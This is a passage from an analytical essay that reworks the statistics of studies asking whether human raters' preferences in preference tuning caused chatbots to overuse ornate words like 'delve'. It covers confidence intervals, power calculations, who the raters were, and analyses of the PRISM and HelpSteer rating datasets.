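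Participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time, or roughly 2,116 times against 1,923. The result would have been even if about 97 choices had gone the other way. A chi-square test comparing these counts with the even split expected by chance gave χ² = 9.4 and p < 0.01. Juzek and Ward concluded that people "systematically and significantly" prefer texts with more of these words.

### Whether 52.4% differs from a coin toss

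The chi-square test treats the 4,039 ratings as if each came from a different person judging a different pair, but they came from 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. Suppose the high-scoring abstract in one pair happens to explain its findings more clearly. Most of the 135 or so people who see that pair will choose it, for a reason unrelated to the words. Their choices are strong evidence about that pair, but they count for little more than a single observation about whether the words attract readers in general.

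Ratings also cluster by participant. Someone who dislikes flowery writing will bring that dislike to all 20 pairs, so the 20 ratings are partly one opinion recorded 20 times. An analysis that ignores such clustering overstates how much evidence there is and can make a chance result look significant.

Juzek and Ward knew this and also fitted a mixed model, a regression that allows pairs and participants to differ. They estimated the average skew at 0.524 (z = 33.20, p < 0.001). The z-value is the number of standard errors between an estimate and a reference value, and a standard error is the typical size of the estimate's random error. A z beyond about 2 in either direction is significant by the usual standard, so 33.20 looks like overwhelming evidence.

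But the reference value here was zero. The model tested whether participants chose the high-scoring version more than 0% of the time, which nobody doubted. No preference corresponds to 0.5. Juzek and Ward do not report a test against 0.5, but their figures are enough to work one out:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{0.524}{33.20} \approx 0.0158 \qquad z = \frac{0.524 - 0.5}{0.0158} \approx 1.5$$

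A z of 1.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.13. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 49.3% to 55.5%. The best estimate is still that people slightly prefer the words, but by this calculation the experiment did not show that they do.

The p-value of 0.13 may be too low, because the published standard error of 0.016 seems to leave out the effect of repeated ratings by each person. Juzek and Ward report a variance of 0.104 between participants. Taken literally, this would mean that about a fifth of people chose the high-scoring version less than a quarter of the time and another fifth chose it more than three-quarters of the time. With 213 participants, differences that large would by themselves produce a standard error of about 0.022. Differences between pairs plus ordinary chance are enough to account for the published 0.016.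 Perhaps the software treated every combination of person and pair as a separate group. Accounting for any consistent differences between people, even smaller ones, would raise the p-value above 0.13.

Juzek and Ward also cite the low variance between pairs, 0.006, as a sign that the preference was consistent. The standard deviation of the skew is therefore about 0.077, or nearly 8 percentage points, which is about three times the average preference. If the true skews follow a bell curve with that spread, nearly four in ten pairs would lean toward the version with fewer of the words.

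The evidence is much stronger for a narrower claim, that people like these participants prefer the high-scoring versions of these 30 abstracts, because differences between pairs then no longer count as error. But preference can explain the overuse only if people favor the words wherever they appear, and for that claim the 30 pairs are only a sample of the texts that contain them.

The raw ratings could also overturn the criticism. The simplest check is to calculate the skew for each of the 30 pairs and test whether the average differs from 50%. The published figures imply a p-value of about 0.14 for that test. If the raw ratings gave a value well below 0.05, and a model that properly grouped each person's ratings gave the same result, Juzek and Ward's conclusion would stand.

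### The pairs with "nuanced"

After seeing the results, Juzek and Ward noticed that pairs whose high-scoring version contained the adjective "nuanced" had a skew of 46.6%, compared with 54.5% for the rest. About 8 of the 30 pairs must have contained the word for these figures to average 52.4%.

Juzek and Ward acknowledge that they had not planned to set those pairs aside. If they had, the 54.5% would be fairly good evidence of a preference, because it is about 2.4 standard errors above an even split. But a researcher who searches 30 pairs for a word that distinguishes the disappointing ones has dozens to choose from, and some will seem to work by chance. Removing the pairs that went against the hypothesis is also bound to raise the average of the rest.

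The split also fits the hypothesis poorly. The "nuanced" pairs had by far the largest score gaps between the two versions. If people liked the words that preference tuning promotes, those pairs should have shown the strongest preference, but they showed the weakest. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" stood out to participants and put them off, as "delve" may have done in the first experiment, but say that establishing this would take more data. In both experiments, the evidence for a preference depends on excluding pairs with a conspicuous word.

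The table puts the results on one scale. The intervals come from the published coefficients, p-values and variances. They don't account for any consistent differences between participants, so they are probably a little too narrow.

| Experiment and pairs | Skew toward the listed words | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, opening with "delve" | 41.8% | 35% to 49% |
| 2024, all others | 51.7% | 44% to 59% |
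| 2025, all pairs | 52.4% | 49% to 55% |
| 2025, with "nuanced" | 46.6% | 40% to 53% |
| 2025, without "nuanced" | 54.5% | 51% to 58% |

### How many ratings a test needs

A real preference of 52.4% would be hard to detect even with perfectly independent ratings. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning that the study would find the effect four times out of five if it exists. The number of ratings required is

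$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{(0.524 - 0.5)^2} \approx 3{,}400$$

Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors needed for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the chance of detecting the preference from 50% to 80%. The product 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a single choice between two equally attractive options. Because the denominator is squared, halving the preference's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed. Detecting a 51% preference would require nearly 20,000 ratings.

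With 607 ratings, the 2024 experiment had about a 22% chance of detecting a skew of 52.4%. For the half of the pairs that did not open with "delve", the chance was about 13%. The interval for those pairs, 44% to 59%, easily includes the later result, so the lack of a significant preference in 2024 doesn't contradict what Juzek and Ward found in 2025. Across all the 2024 pairs, the skew was about 47%, in the opposite direction, but the pairs that opened with "delve" caused this, and the second experiment left that word out.

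A study needs more ratings when they are clustered. The standard error published for the 2025 experiment is about twice what independent ratings would have given, so its 4,039 ratings carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A study clustered in the same way would need about four times 3,400 ratings, or nearly 14,000.

Hiring more people to judge the same 30 pairs would not be enough, however. If a study has $k$ pairs and $m$ ratings of each, and differences between participants are small, the standard error is approximately

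$$\sqrt{\frac{0.006}{k} + \frac{0.243}{k \times m}}$$

The first term comes from differences between pairs and the second from chance variation in individual choices. Raising $m$ shrinks only the second. With 30 pairs, the standard error could not fall below 0.014 however many people took part, and the study would have at most a 40% chance of detecting a skew of 52.4%. Adding pairs shrinks both terms, so a study needs fewer ratings in total if it collects a few on each of many pairs.

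| Ratings per pair | Pairs needed for 80% power | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | 107 | 14,400 |
| 50 | 148 | 7,400 |
| 20 | 248 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 413 | 4,100 |

The second experiment collected almost as many ratings as the bottom row requires, but for 30 pairs instead of about 400. Word-swapped pairs would probably work even better, because readers would have fewer reasons unrelated to word choice for preferring one version.

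### Which words the experiments covered

The best-known overused words are almost absent from this evidence. The abstracts in the second experiment did not contain "intricate" or any form of "delve", so its result does not apply to either word.

The first experiment included "intricate" only alongside other listed words. Each abstract received four of the 21 words at random, so "intricate" would have been among them in about six of the 30 test pairs. At 20 ratings per pair, that gives about 120 ratings. Even if "intricate" had been the only difference within each pair, a sample that small could reliably detect only a skew of about 63% or more.

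In practice, neither experiment tested the word "tapestry". It is not among the 21 words of the first experiment, and it is missing from the second paper's table of the words whose use rose most from base to instruct model and from its list of 32 words that earlier researchers had singled out. It could have appeared in one of the Llama abstracts, but that is unlikely in 100-word summaries of biomedical research.

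Juzek and Ward also used only abstracts. A reader might accept "underscores" in a summary of a clinical trial but find it pompous in a reply about packing for a holiday. Neither experiment can show how people react to such words in everyday replies, which make up much of an assistant's work.

### Later evidence about readers' choices

No one seems to have published a replication of either experiment, or a new experiment that changes only the overused words and asks people which version they prefer. Juzek and colleagues cite the 2025 paper among the evidence that "implicates" preference tuning, but did not test readers' preferences again. The claim that people favor these words still depends mainly on the 4,039 ratings.

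Other researchers have asked people to compare whole texts. In a pilot for *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, 20 experts in language technology judged 200 pairs of passages, mostly from the introductions of papers in their field. Each pair contained the published original and a rewrite by GPT-3.5, which the researchers prompted with a request such as "Improve the following". The experts rated the rewrites as easier to understand and more exciting, although their comments about language models were negative. The rewrites had longer and more complex words than the originals. But some of the prompts asked the model to improve grammar or coherence, so the experts may have preferred the rewrites for their better sentences, despite the vocabulary.

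*LLM or Human?* (2026) compares research abstracts written by people, written by people and edited by a model, and written entirely by a model. Overall, 45% of participants chose the edited version, while 27% or 28% chose each of the others. Most of this preference came from people who had been told how each abstract was produced, 55% of whom chose the edited one. Among those who had to guess, there was no significant difference. One participant praised an edited abstract for its "better choice of words", while another liked edited text for being less complex, so people who made the same choice could disagree about the vocabulary.

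Readers who strongly disliked the words might delete them when given the chance. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited a model's text to match their own style. Several words associated with AI writing appeared about 15 to 30 times each in the text, and participants removed each of them only twice. They removed every instance of "dive" and "endeavor", but each appeared fewer than ten times. This suggests that most people did not object to the words enough to change them. It is poor evidence that anyone liked them, since leaving a word alone takes no effort.

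The largest body of data comes from *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026), which covers 124,615 human reviews of 32,638 papers submitted between 2018 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Zheng measured how heavily each abstract used words of three or more syllables, excluding technical terms. "Intricate" and "underscore" count, but "delve" is too short. The analysis controlled for the use of technical terms, variation in sentence length and abstract length.

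In 2018, papers whose abstracts used more of these long general words got higher scores, by 0.142 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in use. If scores are roughly bell-shaped and two otherwise similar papers differ by one standard deviation in their use of these words, the paper that uses more would get the higher score about 54% of the time. By 2025 the advantage had disappeared, with a coefficient of −0.015. The average abstract also used many more of these words by then, with the sharpest rise after 2023.

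The coefficient may have declined because the papers changed, not because reviewers changed their minds. Perhaps good authors used to favor long words, and weaker authors later adopted them with a chatbot's help. To test this, Zheng compared the human scores with those from 81,850 reviews of the same conference's submissions, all written in early 2025 by a single family of language models using the same prompt. The models applied one standard to papers from every year, so a change in the papers should have affected their scores too. The models' coefficient barely moved, from 0.080 to 0.082. The difference between the human and model trends was statistically significant, and when Zheng repeated the analysis with 40 random word lists, the differences between the two trends centered on zero.

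This is good evidence that human judges can lose a liking for ornate vocabulary within a few years, but weaker evidence that they ever had one. Zheng measured only the abstracts, while reviewers read whole papers, and researchers who wrote "comprehensive" instead of "full" in 2018 may also have run better experiments. The comparison with the models helps explain the change over time, but it can't show what caused the original advantage. Showing that would require changing the words while keeping everything else the same.

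### What a decisive experiment would look like

Such an experiment would take ordinary assistant responses, including emails, explanations and advice as well as scientific summaries, and make a second version of each by swapping an ornate word for a plain one or the reverse. Half of the originals would contain the ornate word and half the plain one. An editor who doesn't know the hypothesis would reject any swap that changes the meaning or sounds wrong. In a separate set of pairs, one version would include a sentence about how important something is and the other would leave it out.

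Ten words would be manageable, for example "delve", "intricate", "tapestry", "underscore", "nuanced" and five that have attracted less attention. With 50 pairs per word and 10 ratings per pair, the study would collect 5,000 ratings. Each of 500 participants would judge one pair per word, so nobody would see the same ornate word tested twice and start looking for it. Participants would also judge ten pairs in which one plain word replaces another, such as "start" for "begin", mixed in with the others to hide the study's purpose and provide a baseline. If the study lost participants at the same rate as the 2025 experiment, it would need to recruit about 940 people to keep 500.

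Participants would have to choose one version, as many paid raters do, and then say whether they had noticed a difference. The second question would capture the same information as the "Tie" option that Bharadwaj and colleagues gave participants who compared pairs of responses. This information matters because people could choose the ornate version 52.4% of the time for different reasons. Everyone might prefer it very slightly, or four-fifths of people might choose at random while the rest pick it 62% of the time. Those who noticed a difference could also say what it was, which would show whether they were reacting to the word.

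The researchers would publish the word list, the exclusion rules and the main test before collecting any data. If they expected people to dislike "delve" and "nuanced", they would say so then, so that the result could confirm or contradict the prediction. They would analyze the choices with a logistic mixed model that accounts for which person and which pair each choice came from. An intercept of zero in this model means an even split, because the logarithm of even odds is zero, so the standard test of the intercept would test whether people prefer one version.

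If pairs varied as much as they did in 2025, and participants' individual leanings typically differed by about 5 percentage points, this design would have about an 84% chance of detecting an average preference of 52.4%. For a single word, it could reliably detect only preferences of about 57% or more. Detecting a 52.4% preference for "intricate" alone would take several thousand ratings of that word. An average of exactly 50% across all words would rule out any overall preference above about 51.6%.

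## Whether recruited participants stand in for the original raters

The participants in Juzek and Ward's experiments were not the raters who trained the early chat models. The participants may have heard that chatbots overuse certain words, and they differed from the original raters in country, working conditions and the kind of text they read. Any of these differences could hide a preference the original raters had or create one they lacked.

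### Public awareness of the words

The raters who helped train the first ChatGPT worked before its release in November 2022, when nobody associated "delve" with chatbots. That changed quickly in the spring of 2024, when scientists on social media began discussing the word's rise and OpenAI acknowledged the overuse. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) recounts how the investor Paul Graham was open to a business pitch until he noticed that it used "delve". The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* opens by listing "delve", "intricate", "underscore" and "commendable" as words that readers may recognize as ChatGPT's.

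Juzek and Ward suspect that this publicity explains why participants in their first experiment disliked abstracts that opened with "delve". The participants were probably young and comfortable with technology, so many may have known the word's reputation. If so, they disliked the word because models had overused it, and the result cannot show how raters felt about it in 2022. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can blame publicity whenever people dislike a well-known word.

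The alternative is that readers have always disliked needless ornament. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2005) provides the best-known evidence, from five experiments with Stanford undergraduates. In the first, 71 students each read an excerpt from a graduate school application and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original, and others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every third noun, verb or adjective (moderately altered) or all of them (heavily altered) with the longest suitable synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident admission), the originals averaged 0.67, the moderately altered versions −0.17 and the heavily altered ones −2.1.

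Automatic replacement may simply have produced bad prose, so Oppenheimer also tried the reverse. He replaced words of nine or more letters with short synonyms in a sociology dissertation abstract full of long words. This should have damaged the text too, but readers rated the author of the simplified version as more intelligent, at 4.80 on a seven-point scale against 4.26. In another experiment, students read one of two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Those who read the more complex translation rated the author as less intelligent, whether or not they knew it was Descartes.

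The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Oppenheimer reports p < 0.05 for the main comparison in each of these three experiments, but the published test statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.09 for the applications, 0.06 for Descartes and 0.05 for the dissertation. The trend across the three versions of the applications is significant, at about 0.04, and three results in the same direction are more convincing than any one of them. However, the clearest drop in ratings came from replacing nearly every important word. The version with a third as many replacements did not differ reliably from the original, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a single word like "intricate".

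Another of Oppenheimer's experiments suggests how publicity could turn a liking for a word into a dislike. Texts that are hard to read usually make their authors seem less intelligent, as he confirmed with an awkward font. But when he printed an application on a printer that was low on toner, readers rated its author as more intelligent than when they saw a clean copy (5.0 versus 4.0). Oppenheimer argues that they could see why the text was hard to read, tried to ignore the difficulty and overcorrected. Readers who once took "delve" as a mild sign of quality might overcorrect in the same way after learning that chatbots overuse it. The toner experiment had just 27 participants and did not involve word choice, so this is only a possibility.

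The two explanations for the dislike of "delve" make different predictions:

| Comparison | If publicity caused the dislike | If readers dislike needless ornament |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from before 2024 | No dislike of "delve" | The same dislike |
| Ornate words with no AI reputation, such as "ascertain" | No dislike | Dislike when a plain word would do |
| Participants who don't associate "delve" with AI | No dislike | Dislike |

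For the last comparison, researchers should wait until participants have finished rating before asking whether they associate words like "delve" with chatbots, because the question itself could create the association. People who already make it may also differ from others in age or education. A stronger test would tell a random half of the participants beforehand that chatbots overuse certain words. If that half disliked the words more than the other half did, the result would at least show that publicity can cause the dislike.

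Juzek and Ward's first experiment slightly favors the publicity explanation. Participants were roughly neutral about the test abstracts that did not open with "delve", although these also contained several listed words. A general dislike of ornate words should have lowered their ratings too. But "This study delves into" is also a needless phrase in a prominent place, so it could irritate a reader who had never heard of ChatGPT.

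### Where the raters came from

The reaction to Graham's post seemed to support Alex Hern's conjecture, published in The Guardian, that "delve" came from the business English of African raters. According to *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?*, many of the people who angrily defended the word were Nigerian, and Nigerian English more often uses a heightened register in which "delve" is unremarkable. The article also describes a version of this explanation without raters, in which models picked up the regional usage from internet text.

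Juzek and Ward found no support for the conjecture when they looked up their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, a set of text collections from countries where people speak English. But the collections for most varieties of English contain only about a million words each, which is very little for studying rare words.

Suppose English speakers generally use "delve" twice per million words, close to the rate of 2.23 that Juzek and Ward found in a much larger collection of mostly news text. A sample of a million words would contain two occurrences on average, but about one sample in seven would contain four or more by chance. Only a count of six or more would be significant evidence of a higher rate. If Nigerians used the word twice as often as other people, a sample of their English would reach six only 22% of the time. The chance would be 55% if they used it three times as often,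 and 81% if they used it four times as often. The check could therefore easily have missed a dialect in which "delve" is two or three times as common.

Counting all 21 words together would be more sensitive. At the rates in the news collection, they would occur about 68 times per million words, enough to detect a dialect that used them a third more often, although "boasts" and "realm" would make up a third of the total. But the conjecture is about which of two responses people choose, and the corpus would only measure what they write. They may be impressed by a word they never write themselves, such as "delve".

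In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) looked for traces of the raters in the models, using a change at Scale AI, a company that supplies data workers to AI developers. In March 2024, workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan lost access to its platform, Remotasks. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Chooi therefore assumed that Nigerians had probably helped train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, although Meta has not confirmed that it used Scale AI for either.

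Chooi had the base and tuned versions of both models answer the same prompts, then compared how often each pair of neighboring words occurred in their answers and in samples of Nigerian and US English. The distances below can range from 0, when word pairs occur at the same rates in both texts, to 1, when the texts have no word pairs in common.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | Difference |
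|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

In Chooi's table, the tuned Llama 2 moved away from both Nigerian and American English, but further from American. Chooi describes this as a move toward Nigerian English. Llama 3.1 also moved away from both, but slightly further from Nigerian. These shifts are very small, and Chooi reports no margin of error. The base models also started closer to the Nigerian sample, even though American English dominates the internet text they were trained on. This suggests that the two samples differ in genre as well as dialect, a problem Chooi acknowledges.

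The counts for "delve" are too small to support any conclusion. In the Nigerian sample, 5 of about 401,000 word pairs contained it, compared with 22 of 7 million in the US sample, so the Nigerian rate was about four times as high. Those five pairs may come from only three uses, because a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to two pairs. Tuning raised the count from 1 to 7 in Llama 2 and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1. If anything, these results are evidence against the conjecture, because the model that Nigerians probably did not help train used the word at a higher rate.

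Chooi found that the tuned Llama 2 used "it is" and "is not" instead of contractions more often than Llama 3.1 did, a pattern also found in formal Nigerian English. Raters who valued formality could have caused this, but so could differences in the example responses used for supervised fine-tuning.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 raters through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI, and 19 of them answered a voluntary survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The remaining seven countries had about one person each. Zimbabwe was the only African country, and nobody was Nigerian. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an earlier OpenAI team that was 30% Filipino and otherwise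 more likely to be White and American.

These groups are a poor match for Juzek and Ward's Indian and mostly African samples. Age is a closer match, since about three-quarters of the InstructGPT respondents were under 35. Age could matter because most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots appeared, and Juzek and Ward suggest in their later paper that young raters may have passed on their generation's vocabulary.

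OpenAI also selected raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Candidates ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the company generally wanted at least 75% agreement with the researchers' rankings. This would have excluded people with very different ideas of a good response, but someone with a slight preference for "delve" could easily have passed.

Nigerian raters may still have influenced later models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their training, found no further information about raters for GPT-4 or later OpenAI models. Remotasks had Nigerian workers, but nobody outside the companies knows how many of them compared chatbot responses, or for which models.

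### Hurried raters and the signs of quality

Juzek and Ward's own explanation, that hurried raters treat educated vocabulary as a sign of quality, does not depend on dialect. They acknowledge that they could not ethically reproduce the pressure and low pay that many raters face.

In research on essay scoring, essays with more sophisticated vocabulary tend to receive higher marks, which makes their explanation plausible. Juzek and Ward cite two such studies, by McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy (2010) and by Kim and Crossley (2018). Oppenheimer himself cites a 1999 study in which students who used more long words in class assignments also did better on exams, including multiple-choice ones.

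These findings are compatible with Oppenheimer's experiments. Students who know many words tend to know more about the subject and organize their essays better, so a marker can give high marks to essays with rich vocabulary without rewarding the words themselves. Oppenheimer removed this link between vocabulary and content by changing only the words. He also studied long words that were needless. Skilled writers usually pick a long word because it is more exact, and Oppenheimer accepts that readers may well approve of it then. In Princeton University's *Mind matters* (2009), he adds that people can rate a text with long words as very intelligent and still rate a simpler version higher.

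The two responses a rater compares usually differ in content as well as vocabulary. Raters could therefore choose the response with more ornate words most of the time, perhaps because its content is better, yet prefer the plain version when only the words differ. A reward model trained on their choices might still learn to reward ornate words, so a negative result from a word-swap experiment would not rule out the raters' choices as a cause of the overuse.

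Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a similar pattern in ratings from before "delve" became notorious. They told models to write either in simple language, as if to a child, or in complex language, like an expert using long words and technical terms. Crowdworkers gave the complex responses slightly higher scores for quality, and across all responses the correlation between perceived complexity and quality was 0.53. But the instructions changed much more than the vocabulary. When the researchers checked a subset of the responses themselves, the more complex ones contained fewer factual errors, so raters who took complexity as a sign of accuracy would often have been right.

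It is also unclear how hurried the early raters were. In *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, an investigation for the news agency AFP, Rojas describes AI data work in general as precarious and usually paying only a few dollars. But 17 of the 19 people in OpenAI's survey agreed that their pay was fair, and 18 found the work enjoyable. Unhappy raters may not have replied, and a team of 40 may have had better conditions than the larger workforces behind later models.

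The InstructGPT raters also had a slower task. They scored each response from 1 to 7, answered a series of yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, whereas Juzek and Ward's participants only clicked on one of two abstracts. The slower task would have made it harder for the InstructGPT raters to judge by a quick impression.

Juzek and Ward excluded hasty and inattentive participants, which also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because people who skim are the most likely to judge by vocabulary. Keeping everyone would not solve this, because some of those they removed were probably clicking at random, which pulls the result toward 50%. A better test would give a random half of the participants a short time limit. If hurried raters rely on vocabulary, the limit should increase their preference for the ornate versions. Oppenheimer offers some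 support for this, noting that people under time pressure are less likely to correct for irrelevant influences on their judgment.

### The kind of text and the instructions

Scientific abstracts were probably a very small part of what the early raters read. Of about 48,000 InstructGPT prompts, 45% were requests for original text, 13% were open questions, 11% were requests for ideas, and only 4% were requests for summaries. OpenAI's illustrative examples include requests for a Facebook ad aimed at parents, rap lyrics based on a news article, and a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. Another example is a request for a summary that a second-grader could understand, and "intricate" would be too difficult a word for that.

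Juzek and Ward's explanation assumes that a general liking for academic-sounding answers would carry over into scientific abstracts, but their experiments did not test this. Using abstracts could also bias the result in either direction. Participants who can't follow the biology may rely more on vocabulary than they would when judging a packing list. But ornate words stand out less in an abstract, where every sentence is formal, so participants may not react to them.

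OpenAI's published instructions give raters no reason to favor ornate words. For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, the company told raters that helpful responses should use clear language and not ramble. In borderline cases, raters were to choose the response they would rather get from a customer assistant. That might favor polite, slightly formal answers, but it is unlikely to favor words like "tapestry". The instructions changed during the project, and the published excerpt is from the evaluations, not the collection of training data. Raters may also have considered words like "delve" clear.

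OpenAI's handling of ties matters more when a preference is weak. OpenAI encouraged raters to give equal ranks to responses of similar quality, and it left tied pairs out of the reward model's training data. Juzek and Ward's participants had to choose one version even when they saw no real difference. Many of the choices behind the 52.4% preference might have been ties under OpenAI's procedure, in which case the reward model would not have learned from them.

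## Finding word preferences in existing ratings

People who rated chatbot responses before the spring of 2024 probably didn't know that chatbots overuse "delve". Many of their ratings are public, so researchers can look for a preference for ornate words without recruiting new raters. But two responses to the same request usually differ in more than one word, so researchers have to separate the word's effect from the effects of the other differences.

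### Comparing responses to the same prompt

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) estimated the effects of twelve features of responses in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. PRISM's participants were crowdworkers born in 75 countries, who each typed an opening prompt and rated responses from up to four models on a scale of 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses from 21 models.

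Chen and colleagues treated each rating as a sum of separate contributions. In simplified notation, the rating $s$ of a response is

$$s = a + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \dots + b_{12} x_{12} + m + p + e$$

Here $a$ is a baseline for the conversation, and $x_1$ to $x_{12}$ are the twelve features of the response, such as its length. Each coefficient $b$ is the change in rating points associated with an increase of one standard deviation in its feature. The terms $m$ and $p$ adjust for the model that wrote the response and the response's position on the screen, and $e$ is the residual.

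The baseline matters because people and prompts differ. Suppose one participant asks about the history of lace, gets two responses that both contain "intricate", and rates them 85 and 90. A stricter participant asks for a packing list, gets two responses without the word, and rates them 50 and 55. Pooling the four ratings would make "intricate" look worth 35 points. With a separate baseline for each conversation, these ratings provide no evidence about the word, because neither participant saw both a response with it and one without it.

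Responses to the same prompt still differ in other ways. A 200-word response has about four times as many places for "intricate" as a 50-word one, so if people like long responses, they will seem to like the word too. Lists and headings cause the same problem if responses that have them also tend to have ornate words. The source model matters because a more capable model may both answer better and write "delve" more often. A regression that includes length, formatting and source model compares responses that are alike in these respects.

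These controls can also remove part of a real preference. Sentences about how much a finding matters make a response longer, so holding length fixed hides some of their appeal. And if only one model wrote "tapestry", the regression couldn't show whether raters liked the word or that model's responses in general.

### What PRISM participants rewarded

The table shows some of the coefficients from PRISM, in rating points per standard deviation.

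| Feature | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.05 |
| Lexical diversity | −0.07 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

Lexical diversity is the only one of the twelve features that measures vocabulary in general, and its coefficient is close to zero. Chen and colleagues give no standard error for it, but the standard errors they give for other features run from 0.16 to 0.31, so an effect as large as one point is unlikely. They also found no clear sign that participants split into a group that likes varied vocabulary and a group that dislikes it, which could also produce an average near zero.

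However, this result provides very little evidence about ornate words. The measure of lexical diversity is roughly the average number of words before repetition pushes the proportion of different words below a fixed level. "We use big red vans to move old beds" is as diverse as a sentence can be because no word repeats, but all its words are plain. Replacing "detailed" with "intricate" usually leaves the score unchanged, because it swaps one word that occurs once for another. The median response was also only 57 words long, which is short for this measure.

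Chen and colleagues included lexical diversity as a stand-in for creativity, but it was a poor one. On a standardized scale, its association with participants' views of how creative the chosen response was was only 0.01, compared with 0.06 for lists and headings.

This analysis could easily count ornate words directly by adding a thirteenth feature, the number of words in a response that are on Juzek and Ward's list of 32. The ratings predate the publicity, and they cover conversations about personal values, controversial topics and whatever else participants wanted to discuss, not just scientific abstracts.

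PRISM is probably too small to test individual words, though. If the average response is close to the median length, the dataset contains about 1.7 million words. Even if all 21 models had used "delves" as often as ChatGPT-3.5 did in scientific abstracts, it would occur only about 300 times. The median gap between the highest and lowest ratings in a conversation is 52 points, so a test with 300 occurrences could reliably detect only an effect of at least 4 or 5 points. A preference as strong as the 52.4% skew in Juzek and Ward's second experiment would change ratings by about 2 points. Detecting it would take roughly 1,500 responses that contain a listed word and were rated against responses that don't. There might be that many for the whole list, but probably not for any single word.

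In the later turns of the conversations, participants rated two responses from the same model, so differences between models could not affect the result. Chen and colleagues had 17,908 such pairs. The weights they had estimated from the opening turns predicted the preferred response in 54.8% of these pairs. Length still had a positive coefficient, but it was 1.84 points instead of 5.56. A word preference that also appeared in these pairs would be much more convincing than one that appeared only when participants compared different models.

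### The preference for probable text

Existing ratings also provide an estimate of typicality bias, the tendency to prefer text that a language model finds likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this bias makes tuned models repeat a few stock answers. They write the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \varepsilon(x)$$

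where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a base model assigns to it, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters give extra credit to probable text.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates the weight $\alpha$ from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It takes 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tests whether the response that is more probable under a base model tends to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ is 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. At these values, moving a response from one standard deviation less probable than the other response to one standard deviation more probable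 raises its chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

Sampling error is very unlikely to explain weights this far from zero, but the regression doesn't control for length or formatting. Language models usually predict later words better than the first few because they have more context by then, so long responses tend to get higher average probabilities. If HelpSteer's raters liked length as much as PRISM's did, part of the apparent typicality bias could be a preference for longer responses. Rambling or garbled text is also both improbable and unhelpful, and matching responses on correctness may not remove this effect. The true weight could therefore be much lower than 0.57.

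A broader check in the same paper gives a weaker result for the raters who matter most here, those in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project. Five base models assigned probabilities to both responses in 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. In the summarization dataset, the response people preferred was also the more probable one in 51.6% to 56.4% of pairs, depending on the base model. The range was 56.2% to 61.7% in the other three datasets, but GPT-4 labeled one of them and the labels in another were only partly human.

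The HelpSteer estimate suggests that typicality bias would hardly mask a preference for one ornate word in a word-swap test, assuming that a pattern found between whole responses also holds for a single swap. The concern is that raters might mark down "intricate" for being improbable. The estimated weight of 0.57 applies to the average log-probability per token, a token being one of the small pieces of text that a model predicts. Suppose a response has 150 tokens and "intricate" is ten times less probable than "detailed" in its sentence. Replacing "detailed" with "intricate" lowers the average by ln(10)/150, or about 0.015. Multiplying by 0.57 gives a penalty of about 0.009 on the log-odds scale, which would reduce an even split to 49.8%. A 52.4% preference corresponds to 0.096 on that scale, over ten times as much.

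### Searching for whatever predicts choices

The studies so far began with a feature the researchers already had in mind. Another approach is to have a program search the ratings for features that distinguish chosen from rejected responses, then check whether ornate vocabulary is among them.

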